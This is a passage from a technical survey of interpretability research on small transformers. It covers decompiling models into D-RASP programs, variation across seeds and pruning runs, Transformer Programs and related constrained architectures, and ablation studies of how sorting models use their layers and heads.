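| Sort | 1 × 1 | 256 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Count | 1 × 4 | 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Binary Majority Interleave | 2 × 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Unique Copy | 2 × 1 | 64 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Unique Reverse | 2 × 1 | 64 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
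| Unique Bigram Copy | 2 × 4 | 256 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 | – |

On four of the eight tasks, there are fewer programs than graphs. The gap is widest for Most Frequent, where seven graphs reduce to one program. The choice of head can't explain all the extra graphs. If every model had kept one averaging head and nothing else, there would be at most four graphs, one for each head. Binary Majority has six graphs even though its models have only one head. Some graphs must therefore contain extra connections that disappeared when Huang and colleagues replaced learned parts with primitives. For instance, a feed-forward block that barely changes its input becomes a no-op, and an attention table with nearly equal entries becomes uniform selection.

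On Sort, all ten models have the same graph, but there are two different programs among them, probably because a primitive passed the accuracy threshold in some models and narrowly missed it in others.

The correlation for Sort is the most impressive of the four because it averages over 45 pairs of models and the program's attention table has about 150 rows and columns. The 1.00 for Binary Majority is easier to reach, because tables for two bits and a few markers have few entries. For Unique Reverse, 0.67 suggests that even models with the same graph can differ noticeably in their tables. However, the nine models are spread over five graphs, so only four to ten pairs share a graph, and shifts like the one in b's row could lower the correlation without changing behaviour.

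Results across seeds also weaken the link between decompilability and length generalisation. Of the 80 models, 56 decompiled and 56 generalised, but the two groups were not identical. On Unique Bigram Copy, all ten models generalised but only seven decompiled. On Binary Majority Interleave, none generalised but two decompiled, and on Unique Reverse, one more model decompiled than generalised. The two outcomes therefore disagree for at least six models. Some of these may be near misses on a 90% threshold. The finished Unique Bigram Copy program in the previous section had a match accuracy of only 91%, so small differences between runs could easily push others below the threshold.

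### What the seeds mean for comparing architectures

The seed study holds depth and head count fixed for each task and shows how much programs vary when the architecture stays the same. Any comparison between architectures has to take that variation into account.

For Most Frequent, all ten one-layer models gave the same program, and the four-layer, four-head model gave an equivalent one. This is good evidence that three more layers didn't change the main algorithm, although running ten seeds of the larger model too would strengthen it.

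The comparison is much weaker for Unique Reverse, where nine two-layer models gave four different programs. A program from a four-layer model could differ from one of these for reasons unrelated to the extra layers. The comparison is weaker still for Count, because only one of the ten one-layer models generalised and could be decompiled. Its program uses two heads in parallel, whereas the program from the two-layer model uses them in sequence. Running heads in sequence requires at least two layers, but a single program doesn't show whether two-layer models usually learn to do this.

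In the table, programs from two-layer models varied more than those from one-layer models. The 31 one-layer models that decompiled produced at most two different programs per task, while the 25 two-layer models produced between two and four. Depth could explain this, since a second layer adds many possible routes. But the type of task could also explain it, because three of the four two-layer tasks are copying tasks and none of the one-layer tasks are.

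None of the ten models with two layers of two heads each generalised on Binary Majority Interleave. A model with the same settings had narrowly passed the 90% threshold in the main experiments, but that may have been luck. A model with four layers of one head each did better, but results exist for only one seed, so its success could be due to its architecture or to luck.

### Different pruning runs

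One model can also yield several programs, because pruning runs differ in how they trade off size against accuracy. Huang and colleagues checked every pruning run with a match accuracy above 90% for 21 decompilable models. For ten models, all these runs gave the published program. For 17, including those ten, every such run gave a graph that either contained the published graph or was part of it.

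Agreement on the whole program is more convincing than nesting, because a graph that has kept nearly all its connections can easily contain a smaller one. The runs are also not independent. Later pruning stages continue from a selection of first-stage runs, so several final programs can inherit the same early decisions. Still, if the longer programs add corrections to a shared core, their graphs should be nested. For the other four models, at least one run found an acceptable graph that did not nest with the published one.

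### The range of input lengths

The lengths of the test strings can affect whether two models count as using the same algorithm. A model might use the standard method up to length 50 but fail on longer strings. It could still match a model that generalises if the two are compared only on short strings.

Six models from the previous section did well on short strings but failed on the longest ones. Three of them could be decompiled once the program only had to match them on training lengths.

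Comparing programs from those three models with programs from successful ones could show whether failed models learn a fragile version of the right algorithm or a different one. But the test covered only the first pruning stage, so it produced no finished programs to compare. Huang and colleagues report that layer normalisation starts to matter at longer lengths in these models, which would fit a fragile version of the right algorithm.

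The other three models didn't decompile even on short strings. They may use a complicated method at every length, or a simple one that depends on the normalisation.

### Could the method make different models look alike?

A program can match a model on 90% of inputs even if the model uses a second algorithm on the rest. If one program matches each of two models on 90% of inputs, it is guaranteed to match both on only 80%. The mismatched inputs may also be the most informative. Among random strings of 150 fair bits without a tie, one bit value outnumbers the other by exactly two in about 14% of cases. A program could disagree with the model on most of these close cases and still reach 90% match accuracy.

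In practice, the average match accuracy after all stages is 95%, which raises the guaranteed overlap to 90% for a typical pair. The nested graphs also suggest that the part a short program omits is usually a correction rather than an alternative method. Testing one model's program against the other model's outputs would check this directly, especially on close cases and on inputs where one model makes a mistake.

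The library of primitives can also make the extracted programs more similar. The procedure first tries the simplest option, which is a no-op for feed-forward blocks and uniform selection for attention tables, and accepts it if enough predictions stay the same. Two slightly different models can therefore yield identical programs, as the Binary Majority results suggest.

But most operations in the published programs keep their learned tables or functions, and primitives can't account for similarities among those. For Unique Copy, Huang and colleagues also show the tables after rounding but before any primitives replace them. These tables already have the two diagonal patterns, one for matching tokens and one for looking back a single step. On Sort, substituting primitives seems to have made models with the same graph look more different.

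Models that don't decompile introduce a bias that is harder to remove. The program counts leave out 24 of the 80 models in the seed study. The three missing Unique Bigram Copy models generalised to longer strings, and if they use algorithms other than the four already counted, that count is too low.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test that could include such models because it doesn't require a description of either algorithm. The test uses the similarity of two models' internal representations to estimate whether they implement the same algorithm. The paper proves that this similarity is necessary and sufficient for equivalence under its own definition. The test would indicate whether two models match, but it wouldn't produce a program that shows what they have in common.

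### Several explanations for one network

Finding matching programs in different networks would mean less if each network had many equally good explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple explanations in feed-forward networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

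They found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Different sets of gates can compute the same function. For example, XOR can be computed by checking that "a or b" is true and "a and b" is false, or by checking that either "a but not b" or "b but not a" is true.

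The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, although training a network on up to four functions at once reduced this number. Preferring sparse circuits did not narrow the explanations down to one.

Part of this ambiguity matters less for D-RASP. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but a D-RASP program doesn't specify which neurons implement it. Decompilation also takes the program's tables from the model's weights, which leaves less freedom than choosing logic gates to fit a few activations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so many gates give the same outputs on all of them. A D-RASP program has to match the model on strings of up to 150 symbols, which should rule out far more alternatives.

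However, Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in the XOR network, while pruning by gradient descent finds only a few of the possible programs. Agreement between pruning runs may therefore partly reflect a bias in the search. The four models whose graphs didn't nest show that even these transformers can have more than one acceptable explanation.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and helps them change it. Those who do want uniqueness could require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out, or to meet several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects explanations to become unique in larger models should show why.

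Predictive success alone isn't enough to compare architectures. If two models each have several acceptable programs, finding a pair that matches shows that the same description fits both models, but a different pair might not match. A fairer comparison would collect all the acceptable programs for each model and look for the operations that appear in every one.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In an earlier study, *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that changing a transformer's architecture could change the algorithm it learned. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59 and mostly analysed models that represent the numbers as points on circles.

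In the algorithm they call the Clock, the model adds the angles of the two points, just as 10 o'clock plus three hours gives 1 o'clock. This requires multiplying parts of the two inputs, which learned attention makes possible. In the Pizza algorithm, the model averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint to find the sum. For one circle, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

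$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Models compensate by using several circles at once.

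The algorithms can be distinguished without reading the weights, because in a Pizza model the score of the correct answer depends strongly on $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varies among input pairs with the same $a-b$, relative to its overall variation. The ratio was 0.17 in a model with constant attention and 0.85 in one with learned attention. They also measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with learned attention. Both models were accurate, so their answers alone would not have distinguished them.

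Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. One-layer models switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew, and wider models switched at a higher share. Deeper models were less likely to use circles at all, with 6% to 12% of two- to four-layer models doing so, compared with about 34% of one-layer models. However, the one-layer group also covered a wider range of widths.

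Later work disputed whether these were two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied together all the neurons that make up a representation. They concluded that models with constant attention and models with learned attention use the same algorithm, with representations of equivalent shape. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In both kinds of model, groups of neurons respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and combining groups with different intervals narrows the answer to one number.

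The disagreement is largely about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. The same issue applies to the two Unique Bigram Copy programs from the previous section. They are different programs in D-RASP, but at a coarser level both are induction heads that match two tokens instead of one.

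## Transformers built to be readable as programs

Decompiling an ordinary transformer sometimes fails, which leaves its algorithm unknown. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this problem in *Learning Transformer Programs* by restricting the transformer before training, so that every trained model converts directly into Python code. They call these models Transformer Programs.

### Named variables and hard attention

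In a Transformer Program, each head writes to its own slot instead of adding to a shared vector. The residual stream starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each head contributes one more. A variable with $k$ possible values takes up $k$ entries, with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads therefore has a width of $(2 + LH)k$. Adding heads makes the model wider, whereas in GPT-2's layout it makes each head narrower.

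Each head learns which variable to use as its query, which as its key and which as its value, along with a rule that pairs every query value with a single key value, such as position 5 with position 4. The head copies the value from the nearest position that fits the rule, or from the start of the string if none does. A second type of head counts the positions that fit. The feed-forward blocks are lookup tables that read two variables and write a new one. A final linear classifier adds up a learned weight for each variable and outputs the answer with the highest total.

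Gradient descent can't adjust such all-or-nothing choices directly. Training therefore starts with random mixtures of the options, and lowering a "temperature" setting moves each mixture towards a single option. Friedman and colleagues then keep the most likely option for each choice and translate the resulting discrete model into Python code that computes exactly the same function.

In the first test, a model with two layers of one head each learned an induction head on strings of up to ten tokens, with perfect accuracy. The first head copies the previous token, as in the decompiled Unique Copy program. But the head's rule is a list (position 2 looks at position 1, position 3 at position 2, and so on) with no entries beyond the training length.

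### A program for the double histogram

In the double-histogram task, the model must say for each token how many different symbols occur as often as it does. For abbc the answer is 2 1 1 2, because a and c both occur once and b is the only symbol that occurs twice. Friedman and colleagues show part of a learned program, which in simplified form is:

```
count = number of positions with the same token   (layer 1, counting head)
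code  = 4 if count is 0 or 1, otherwise 0         (layer 1, lookup table)
score = score + weight[code]                      (classifier)
```

At a, the count is 1 and the code is 4, which raises the scores of answers above 1. At b, the count is 2 and the code is 0, which raises the scores of 1 and 2 relative to larger answers. This rule of thumb works because the inputs have at most eight tokens, so a symbol that occurs several times leaves little room for others to occur equally often. The rule would be less reliable on much longer strings. A general method would use a second layer to compare the counts at different positions, as the two-layer program by Weiss and colleagues does.

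### How layers and heads shape the code

Each head becomes a Python function with one branch for each case in its rule, and each lookup table becomes another function. Adding heads to a layer gives it more functions that run in parallel, while adding layers allows longer chains of functions, because a function in the third layer can use a result from the second, which can use one from the first.

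A Transformer Program's code grows roughly in proportion to its number of components. One program with four layers, each with 16 heads and eight lookup tables, has 2,145 lines. The full D-RASP translation of a model with four layers and only four heads per layer has over 16 million lines, because it pairs every variable with every other. A head in a Transformer Program reads only one variable for each role, and training has to find the right one.

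The number of possible values, $k$, also affects program length. A rule can need $k$ branches, and a lookup table can need $k^2$ entries, which is 64 for $k = 8$ and 256 for $k = 16$. The two bracket tasks use $k = 16$, and their programs had 9,975 and 5,406 lines before Friedman and colleagues merged equivalent branches and removed unreachable ones. No other program had more than 1,893 lines.

For each task, Friedman and colleagues searched over two or three layers and four or eight heads per layer, although their best histogram model has one layer. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 models with one to four layers and two to 16 heads per layer. They also wrote programs by hand for most of the tasks. In the table, token accuracy is the percentage of tokens the model gets right.

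| Task | Best model in Friedman and colleagues, layers × heads | Token accuracy | Lines after compression | Task accuracy of best model in Lee and colleagues | Hand-written program, layers × heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each token occurs) | 1 × 4 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 1 × 1 |
| Double histogram | 3 × 4 | 98.40 | 423 | 97.45 | – |
| Reverse | 3 × 8 | 99.79 | 713 | 99.79 | 2 × 1 |
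| Sort | 3 × 8 | 99.83 | 635 | 100 | 3 × 5 |
| Frequency ranking (symbols from commonest to rarest) | 3 × 8 | 75.69 | 666 | 16.45 | 2 × 12 |
| Brackets, one type | 3 × 8 | 99.30 | 892 | 98.60 | 6 × 3 |
| Brackets, two types | 3 × 4 | 99.09 | 733 | 95.75 | 6 × 5 |

Both groups report only the best models, not how accuracy changes with the number of layers or heads. The size of the best model doesn't show how many layers and heads a task requires. On Sort, Friedman and colleagues found another program, with two layers of four heads each, that was more than 99% accurate. When they allowed only copying heads, their best Sort model had three layers of two heads each and reached 99.99%.

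The bracket tasks test the effect of depth more directly. The hand-written solutions have six layers, so Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models, keeping 16 heads and eight lookup tables per layer. With one bracket type, the best of five runs reached 97.55%, compared with 98.60% for the selected four-layer model. With two types, the best run reached 96.50%, compared with 95.75% for a two-layer model. The shallower models had an advantage because each was the best of 240 runs. Still, neither six-layer model was perfect, although both had enough layers for a known solution.

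Friedman and colleagues found the same problem when they studied Reverse more closely. Two layers with one head each are enough for this task. The first head finds the position of the end marker, a lookup table subtracts the current position from it, and the second head fetches the token at the resulting position. Trained from a random start on strings of up to 16 tokens, the model got only about 24% of tokens right. When Friedman and colleagues set both heads and the lookup table's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they left only the second head's choice of variables random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. Larger models might do better because one of their additional heads could find a useful rule by chance, but this experiment didn't test that.

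### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

None of these experiments tested length generalisation. Friedman and colleagues trained new models on longer strings, which tests whether a harder version of the task is learnable. Accuracy fell on most tasks when they raised the maximum length from 8 to 16 tokens, and fell further when they also doubled the vocabulary. Ordinary transformers also became less accurate, but in the hardest setting they scored more than 50 percentage points higher.

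A histogram program from Lee and colleagues shows another obstacle to length generalisation. It answered every string in a random test set correctly, but given seven copies of the number 4, it answered 6 at every position. Its counting head returned 7, but the classifier had no label for 7 because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven numbers. Eight copies of a number would cause the same problem, although the counting rule works at any length.

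### Adaptive Transformer Programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to make these models easier to train. During training, their method gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. Copying heads can mix their one-to-one rule with graded attention scores, and counting heads receive information about position.

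On frequency ranking, token accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Accuracy improved most on the double histogram, from 66.78% to 91.81%. But Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40% with the original method, so much of that improvement may come from a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the new method, it averaged 64.98% on frequency ranking, compared with 81.78% for the original. Their version may differ in some detail, but the reported gains are not yet reliable.

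Lai-Dang and colleagues searched over two or three layers and four or eight heads, but they do not report which combination they chose for each task or what difference it made. They also did not test length generalisation. When they trained new models on harder versions of Reverse, accuracy fell from 99.99% to 83.11% with strings of up to 16 tokens, and to 59.35% with strings of that length and a vocabulary of 16.

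### Formulas from the Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aimed for shorter programs with a model called the Discrete Transformer. Its variables are ordinary numbers. Each head copies one number from one position, and each of several small feed-forward networks combines two numbers. After training, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent number. A search program then finds a formula for each small network. For the XOR of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to

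$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, including parity, on which ordinary transformers fail to generalise. This version of parity is easier because the model can read its own earlier answers, as it can on other tasks with a running state. It only has to combine the last answer with the new bit, much as in the step-by-step version by Zhou and colleagues.

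Zhang and colleagues tested models with one to four layers and up to eight heads per layer on three tasks. Adding the last two numbers required one head. A task based on the motion of a spring follows the rule $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, so the model has to fetch two earlier values. One-layer models failed in all three runs with one head and succeeded in all three with two. Zhang and colleagues report no result for two layers with one head each, which would have shown whether a second layer can replace the second head.

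Their results also allow a comparison between models with the same total number of heads and small networks. Every model in this table solved all three tasks.

| Total heads | Total small networks | Layers × heads per layer | Lines: add last two | Lines: spring | Lines: XOR of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 × 4 | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 × 2 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 × 8 | 41 | 71 | 78 |
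| 8 | 8 | 2 × 4 | 60 | 74 | 59 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 × 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |

The deeper model always gave the longer program when there were four heads in total, but there was no consistent pattern with eight. Much of the extra length is duplication, such as several heads fetching the same number. In a model with four layers of four heads, a mild penalty on the output weights cut the spring program from 96 lines to 34 with little loss of accuracy. Spare components also made training slower to converge.

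The sequences had ten elements, and Zhang and colleagues don't report testing longer ones, though a formula that looks back one or two steps would apply at any length. Tasks that combine information from the whole input, such as majority, are harder for this architecture because each head fetches one number instead of averaging over all positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may need more layers as the input grows.

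### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that the compiler turns comparisons between positions into attention matrices, and functions with finitely many inputs into lookup tables. The program's operations roughly determine the layers, so programs for simple tasks, such as reversing a string, compile into very shallow models. Because researchers know the true program in advance, they can use these models to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

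Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a neural network to recover the program from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were equivalent to the originals. They attribute this partly to the simple form of compiled weights, which ordinary training does not produce. The program and the compiler also determine the number of layers in a compiled model, so that number provides no evidence about how a trained model would use its layers.

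### What the constraints change

The code from a Transformer Program describes the final model exactly, whereas a D-RASP program only has to match its model on 90% of inputs. But making the model's choices discrete can reduce accuracy. In one addition experiment, Lee and colleagues measured 90.50% task accuracy partway through training, when the model still used mixtures rather than discrete choices, but the Python program extracted at that point got only 14.16% of answers right.

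Exact code can also be hard to understand. The 2,145-line program mentioned above is meant to rank tokens by frequency. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it should output 4 3 1 but outputs 4 4 1. Lee and colleagues traced the incorrect second token to a head that correctly counts four 4s. The classifier's weights for this count lower the score of the right token, 3, by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, which is enough to reverse their order. This explains one mistake, but they did not recover the program's overall method.

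The constraints also affect which algorithm a model learns. Among the algorithmic tasks, Transformer Programs did better than ordinary transformers only on the histogram tasks, for which Friedman and colleagues had built in a counting head. When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks from a model that found the larger of two numbers, the model learned to select that number with attention instead of computing it.

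Sorting shows the clearest contrast between Transformer Programs and ordinary models. In the two-layer Transformer Program, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones, and the classifier combines many such clues. This method can work on short lists, but it depends on their length. The ordinary one-head model that Huang and colleagues decompiled repeatedly finds the next larger number, and it sorted lists three times as long as those in training. The Transformer Program's extra layer and heads are therefore poor evidence that sorting needs them.

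## Ablation studies of sorting, minimum-finding and majority

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues removed the second layer from hundreds of small trained sorting models and retested them to see whether they had been using it. One attention layer is enough for sorting, but some of the two-layer models relied on the second layer and others did not. The models in the main experiment differed only in their random initial weights, and only those that relied on the second layer could sort much longer lists.

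### The removal test

These models have one head per layer and no position encodings. Each training example is a list of 16 different numbers between 1 and 256, followed by a separator and the same numbers in ascending order. Training uses 60,000 batches of 4,096 new lists. The test lists contain between 2 and 256 numbers.

Gatmiry and colleagues remove the second attention layer by skipping its head but keeping the feed-forward block that follows. Task accuracy on lists of 16 then either stays at about 100% or drops to about zero. They call the models that still work single-stage and those that fail two-stage. Every model fails without its first attention layer. With both layers in place, the two types do equally well on lists of 16, but on longer lists the two-stage models remain almost perfect while the single-stage models get worse.

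In a single-stage model, the head attends mostly to the next number up and partly to numbers slightly above it. The model sometimes gives the right answer even when a wrong number gets the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that attention collects a few candidates and the feed-forward blocks choose among them. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a one-layer model works similarly, although that model did sort longer lists.

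### Crowded lists

Longer lists are harder because their numbers are closer together. When a list contains $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is $(N+1)/(K+1)$. The table gives this average for $N = 256$ and two other figures that follow from random sampling.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 | Places where three gaps in a row equal 1 |
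|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A single gap of 1 is common even in training, at about one per list. Longer runs of consecutive numbers are rare in lists of 16 but common in lists of 128.

Runs of consecutive numbers cause trouble because they spread out a head's attention. Consider a hypothetical head whose attention score falls by 0.2 for each step above the current number, 41. If the remaining numbers are 56, 71 and 86, the head gives 56 about 95% of its attention. If they are a long run starting 42, 43, 44, then 42 gets only about 18% and 43 gets 15%. Eight numbers get more than 4% each, and the feed-forward blocks have to recover 42 from the mixture.

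Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many tokens received more than 4% of the attention in their models. In single-stage models, the average was about 3.6 on lists of 16 and 8.7 on lists eight times as long. In two-stage models, the average was about 1.5 for both heads on lists of 16, and it rose to only 3.1 for the first head on the longer lists.

Crowding causes errors even when the list is no longer than those in training. Single-stage models can't sort 16 consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order, while two-stage models can. The chance that a random list of 16 is consecutive is roughly $2 \times 10^{-23}$, so neither type could have learned such lists from examples. This is good evidence that crowding, rather than the number of tokens, is a large part of why single-stage models fail.

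### How the two layers divide the work

In two-stage models, the first layer mainly handles small gaps between the current number and the next, and the second mainly handles larger ones. As the gap grows, the first head attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, which can't contain the answer. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most two-stage models still predicted the next number correctly whenever the gap was 1. A minority did not, so the way the layers divide the gaps varies between models.

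They also redirected attention to a number they chose and checked whether the model output it. When redirecting the first head, they changed only the signal that bypasses the second head. Across 23 two-stage models that sorted lists of 32 numbers up to 512, redirecting the second head almost always changed the answer, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first head often worked at a gap of 1 but had almost no effect at a gap of 20.

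The layers also work together. At typical gaps, the second head attends to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first head. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first head improves the second head's accuracy by giving it a rough upper limit for its search. Suppose the current number is 250 and the list still contains 262, 275, 290 and 400. If the first head attends to 262 and 275, the second head's scores only have to put the numbers in that neighbourhood in the right order, rather than all 512.

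To test this, they forced the first head to attend to a chosen number while the current number was 250. The second head's attention usually peaked between 250 and the chosen number, and the peak moved up as the chosen number increased, levelling off at around 300. When the first head split its attention among several numbers, the peak stayed close to the smallest, the one a sorting model should prefer. This pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250. The hint therefore seems to matter most at intermediate gaps, and can't by itself explain success on the most crowded lists.

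In a further test, the second head could compute its attention scores from the output of the first feed-forward block alone in 13 of the 15 two-stage models tested, with task accuracy falling by at most 0.05 percentage points. Together with the redirected attention, this result shows that the second layer uses what the first has computed, whereas removing a layer shows only whether the model needs it.

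### The effect of training length

The same one-head design fails on longer lists in single-stage models but succeeds in the model that Huang and colleagues decompiled. A likely reason is that their training lists varied in length and the longest had an average gap of only about 3, so stretches of closely spaced values were common. Their model was also wider and had position encodings.

Further experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues support this explanation. They trained models on lists of 4 to 64 numbers, all drawn from 1 to 256, with 50 random seeds for each length. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 were 89% accurate on 32 consecutive numbers, and those trained on lists of 64 made no errors on 64 consecutive numbers. Two-stage models got runs of consecutive numbers right whenever they had trained on lists of 12 or more.

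Longer training lists also reduce the largest gap a model can handle, because large gaps become rare. Every model fails abruptly beyond its limit. Two-stage models usually manage larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length. Training on very short lists is no better, since even the two-stage models trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers did not generalise perfectly.

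Extra training tasks can also improve length generalisation. Awasthi and Gupta, in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (2023), trained models both to sort a list and to name the next larger element after a given one. Accuracy on lists of 100 was close to zero without the second task, and adding it made accuracy fall much less as the lists got longer. A sorting model has to find the next larger element at every position, so the extra task trains that step directly.

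### Initial weights, width and alphabet size

Whether a model becomes one-stage or two-stage depends heavily on the size of its initial weights. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 models per setting on lists of 16 numbers up to 128. When the initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01, 26% of the models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. A plausible explanation is that the layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and learns first, so if the first layer solves the task early, the second has little left to learn.

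Most models steered in this way generalised as expected for their type. The exceptions were some of the models whose second layer started with weights that were too high. They relied too much on that layer and did worse on long lists. Changing both layers' initial weights together gave about equal numbers of each type at very small values, almost only single-stage models at very large values, and erratic results in between.

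Width also affects whether a model is single-stage or two-stage. With numbers up to 256, every model of width 32 was two-stage and every model of width 80 was single-stage. Increasing the range of numbers had the opposite effect to increasing width. Almost all models were single-stage for numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage for numbers up to 512. Models therefore seem to use the second layer when the first is too narrow to separate the numbers easily. Comparing wide and narrow models of the same depth can thus also mean comparing models that use one layer with models that use two.

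Other tasks also show large differences between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained hundreds of models at each size on addition with examples up to length 35. Accuracy at length 40 varied widely between models with the same number of layers and heads.

### More layers and more heads

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained 50 four-layer models with one head per layer. With equal initial weights in every layer, the models needed the first two, the first three or all four attention layers, and none could sort with only one. When layers two to four started with smaller weights, 14 of the 50 needed only the first. These 14 failed on longer lists, while every model that used at least two attention layers succeeded. Models that used three or four layers did not clearly show the same division of labour by gap size.

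Adding a head changes this result. The table compares architectures of width 64, all trained on lists of 16 numbers.

| Layers × heads per layer | Attention layers the models need | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | fail |
| 1 × 2 | 1 | succeed |
| 2 × 1 | 1 or 2, depending on the seed | only models that need 2 succeed |
| 2 × 2 | 1 | succeed |
| 4 × 1 | 1 to 4, depending on the seed and initial weights | only models that need 2 or more succeed |

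The two one-layer architectures have the same depth and number of weights, and each of the two heads is narrower than the single head, so neither extra parameters nor wider heads can explain the benefit of the second head. The second head also can't work by passing hints, because the two heads run in parallel. Passing hints from one layer to the next is therefore not the only way to sort longer lists. With two heads per layer, two-layer models of both types generalised.

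To see whether models use the second head, Gatmiry and colleagues set one head's output to zero. In all 20 one-layer, two-head models of width 128, removing either head eliminated most of the accuracy, although one head of that size would be wide enough to sort alone. The same happened in every attention layer that a two-layer, two-head model used. Models with three heads per layer also used all of them, but layers with four or eight heads more often had a head that the model could do without.

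Removing a head provides weaker evidence when accuracy falls than when it stays high. Two heads might do nearly the same job, with the feed-forward block adjusted to the sum of their outputs. Setting one to zero would halve that sum and could make the answer wrong, even though neither head had unique information. But such redundancy would not explain why two-head models generalise and one-head, single-stage models don't.

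### How two heads share a sorting task

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) examines what each head learns. Its main model has one layer with two heads and no feed-forward block, and it sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At first, both heads copy overlapping parts of the number range. Later in training they divide the range, with one head supplying the next number in some parts and the other head in the rest.

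Splitting the range makes it easier to separate close numbers. A head that orders a smaller range can use a larger score difference between neighbouring numbers, relative to the overall size of its weights. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained models on lists with smaller gaps, the ranges became smaller and the scores fell more steeply within each range. The steepness multiplied by the average gap stayed roughly constant.

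This could also explain why a second head helps the models in the previous table. If each head covers only part of the range, its scores can fall more steeply there, which would keep attention concentrated even when lists are crowded. Gatmiry and colleagues don't report what each of their two heads does, so this explanation is untested. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test longer lists.

The two heads don't always split the range. On lists with smaller and more uniform gaps, one head learned to copy the next number and the other learned to oppose that copying slightly, which made the model more confident in its correct answers. Replacing the opposing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged. When the gaps varied even less, one head's weights shrank to almost zero. With three or four heads, two still split the range, while the others copied or opposed copying across the whole range.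 The number of heads a model needs therefore depends on its training data as well as the task.

### Finding the minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer, one-head model to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. They again found single-stage and two-stage models, but here the single-stage models did better on longer lists.

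Two-stage models have trouble with lists in which many numbers lie close to the minimum. Single-stage models handle such lists better but have more trouble with some lists that contain repeated numbers. Random numbers crowd closer to the minimum as lists get longer. The gap between the two smallest is about 240 on average among 16 numbers, but only about 16 among 256.

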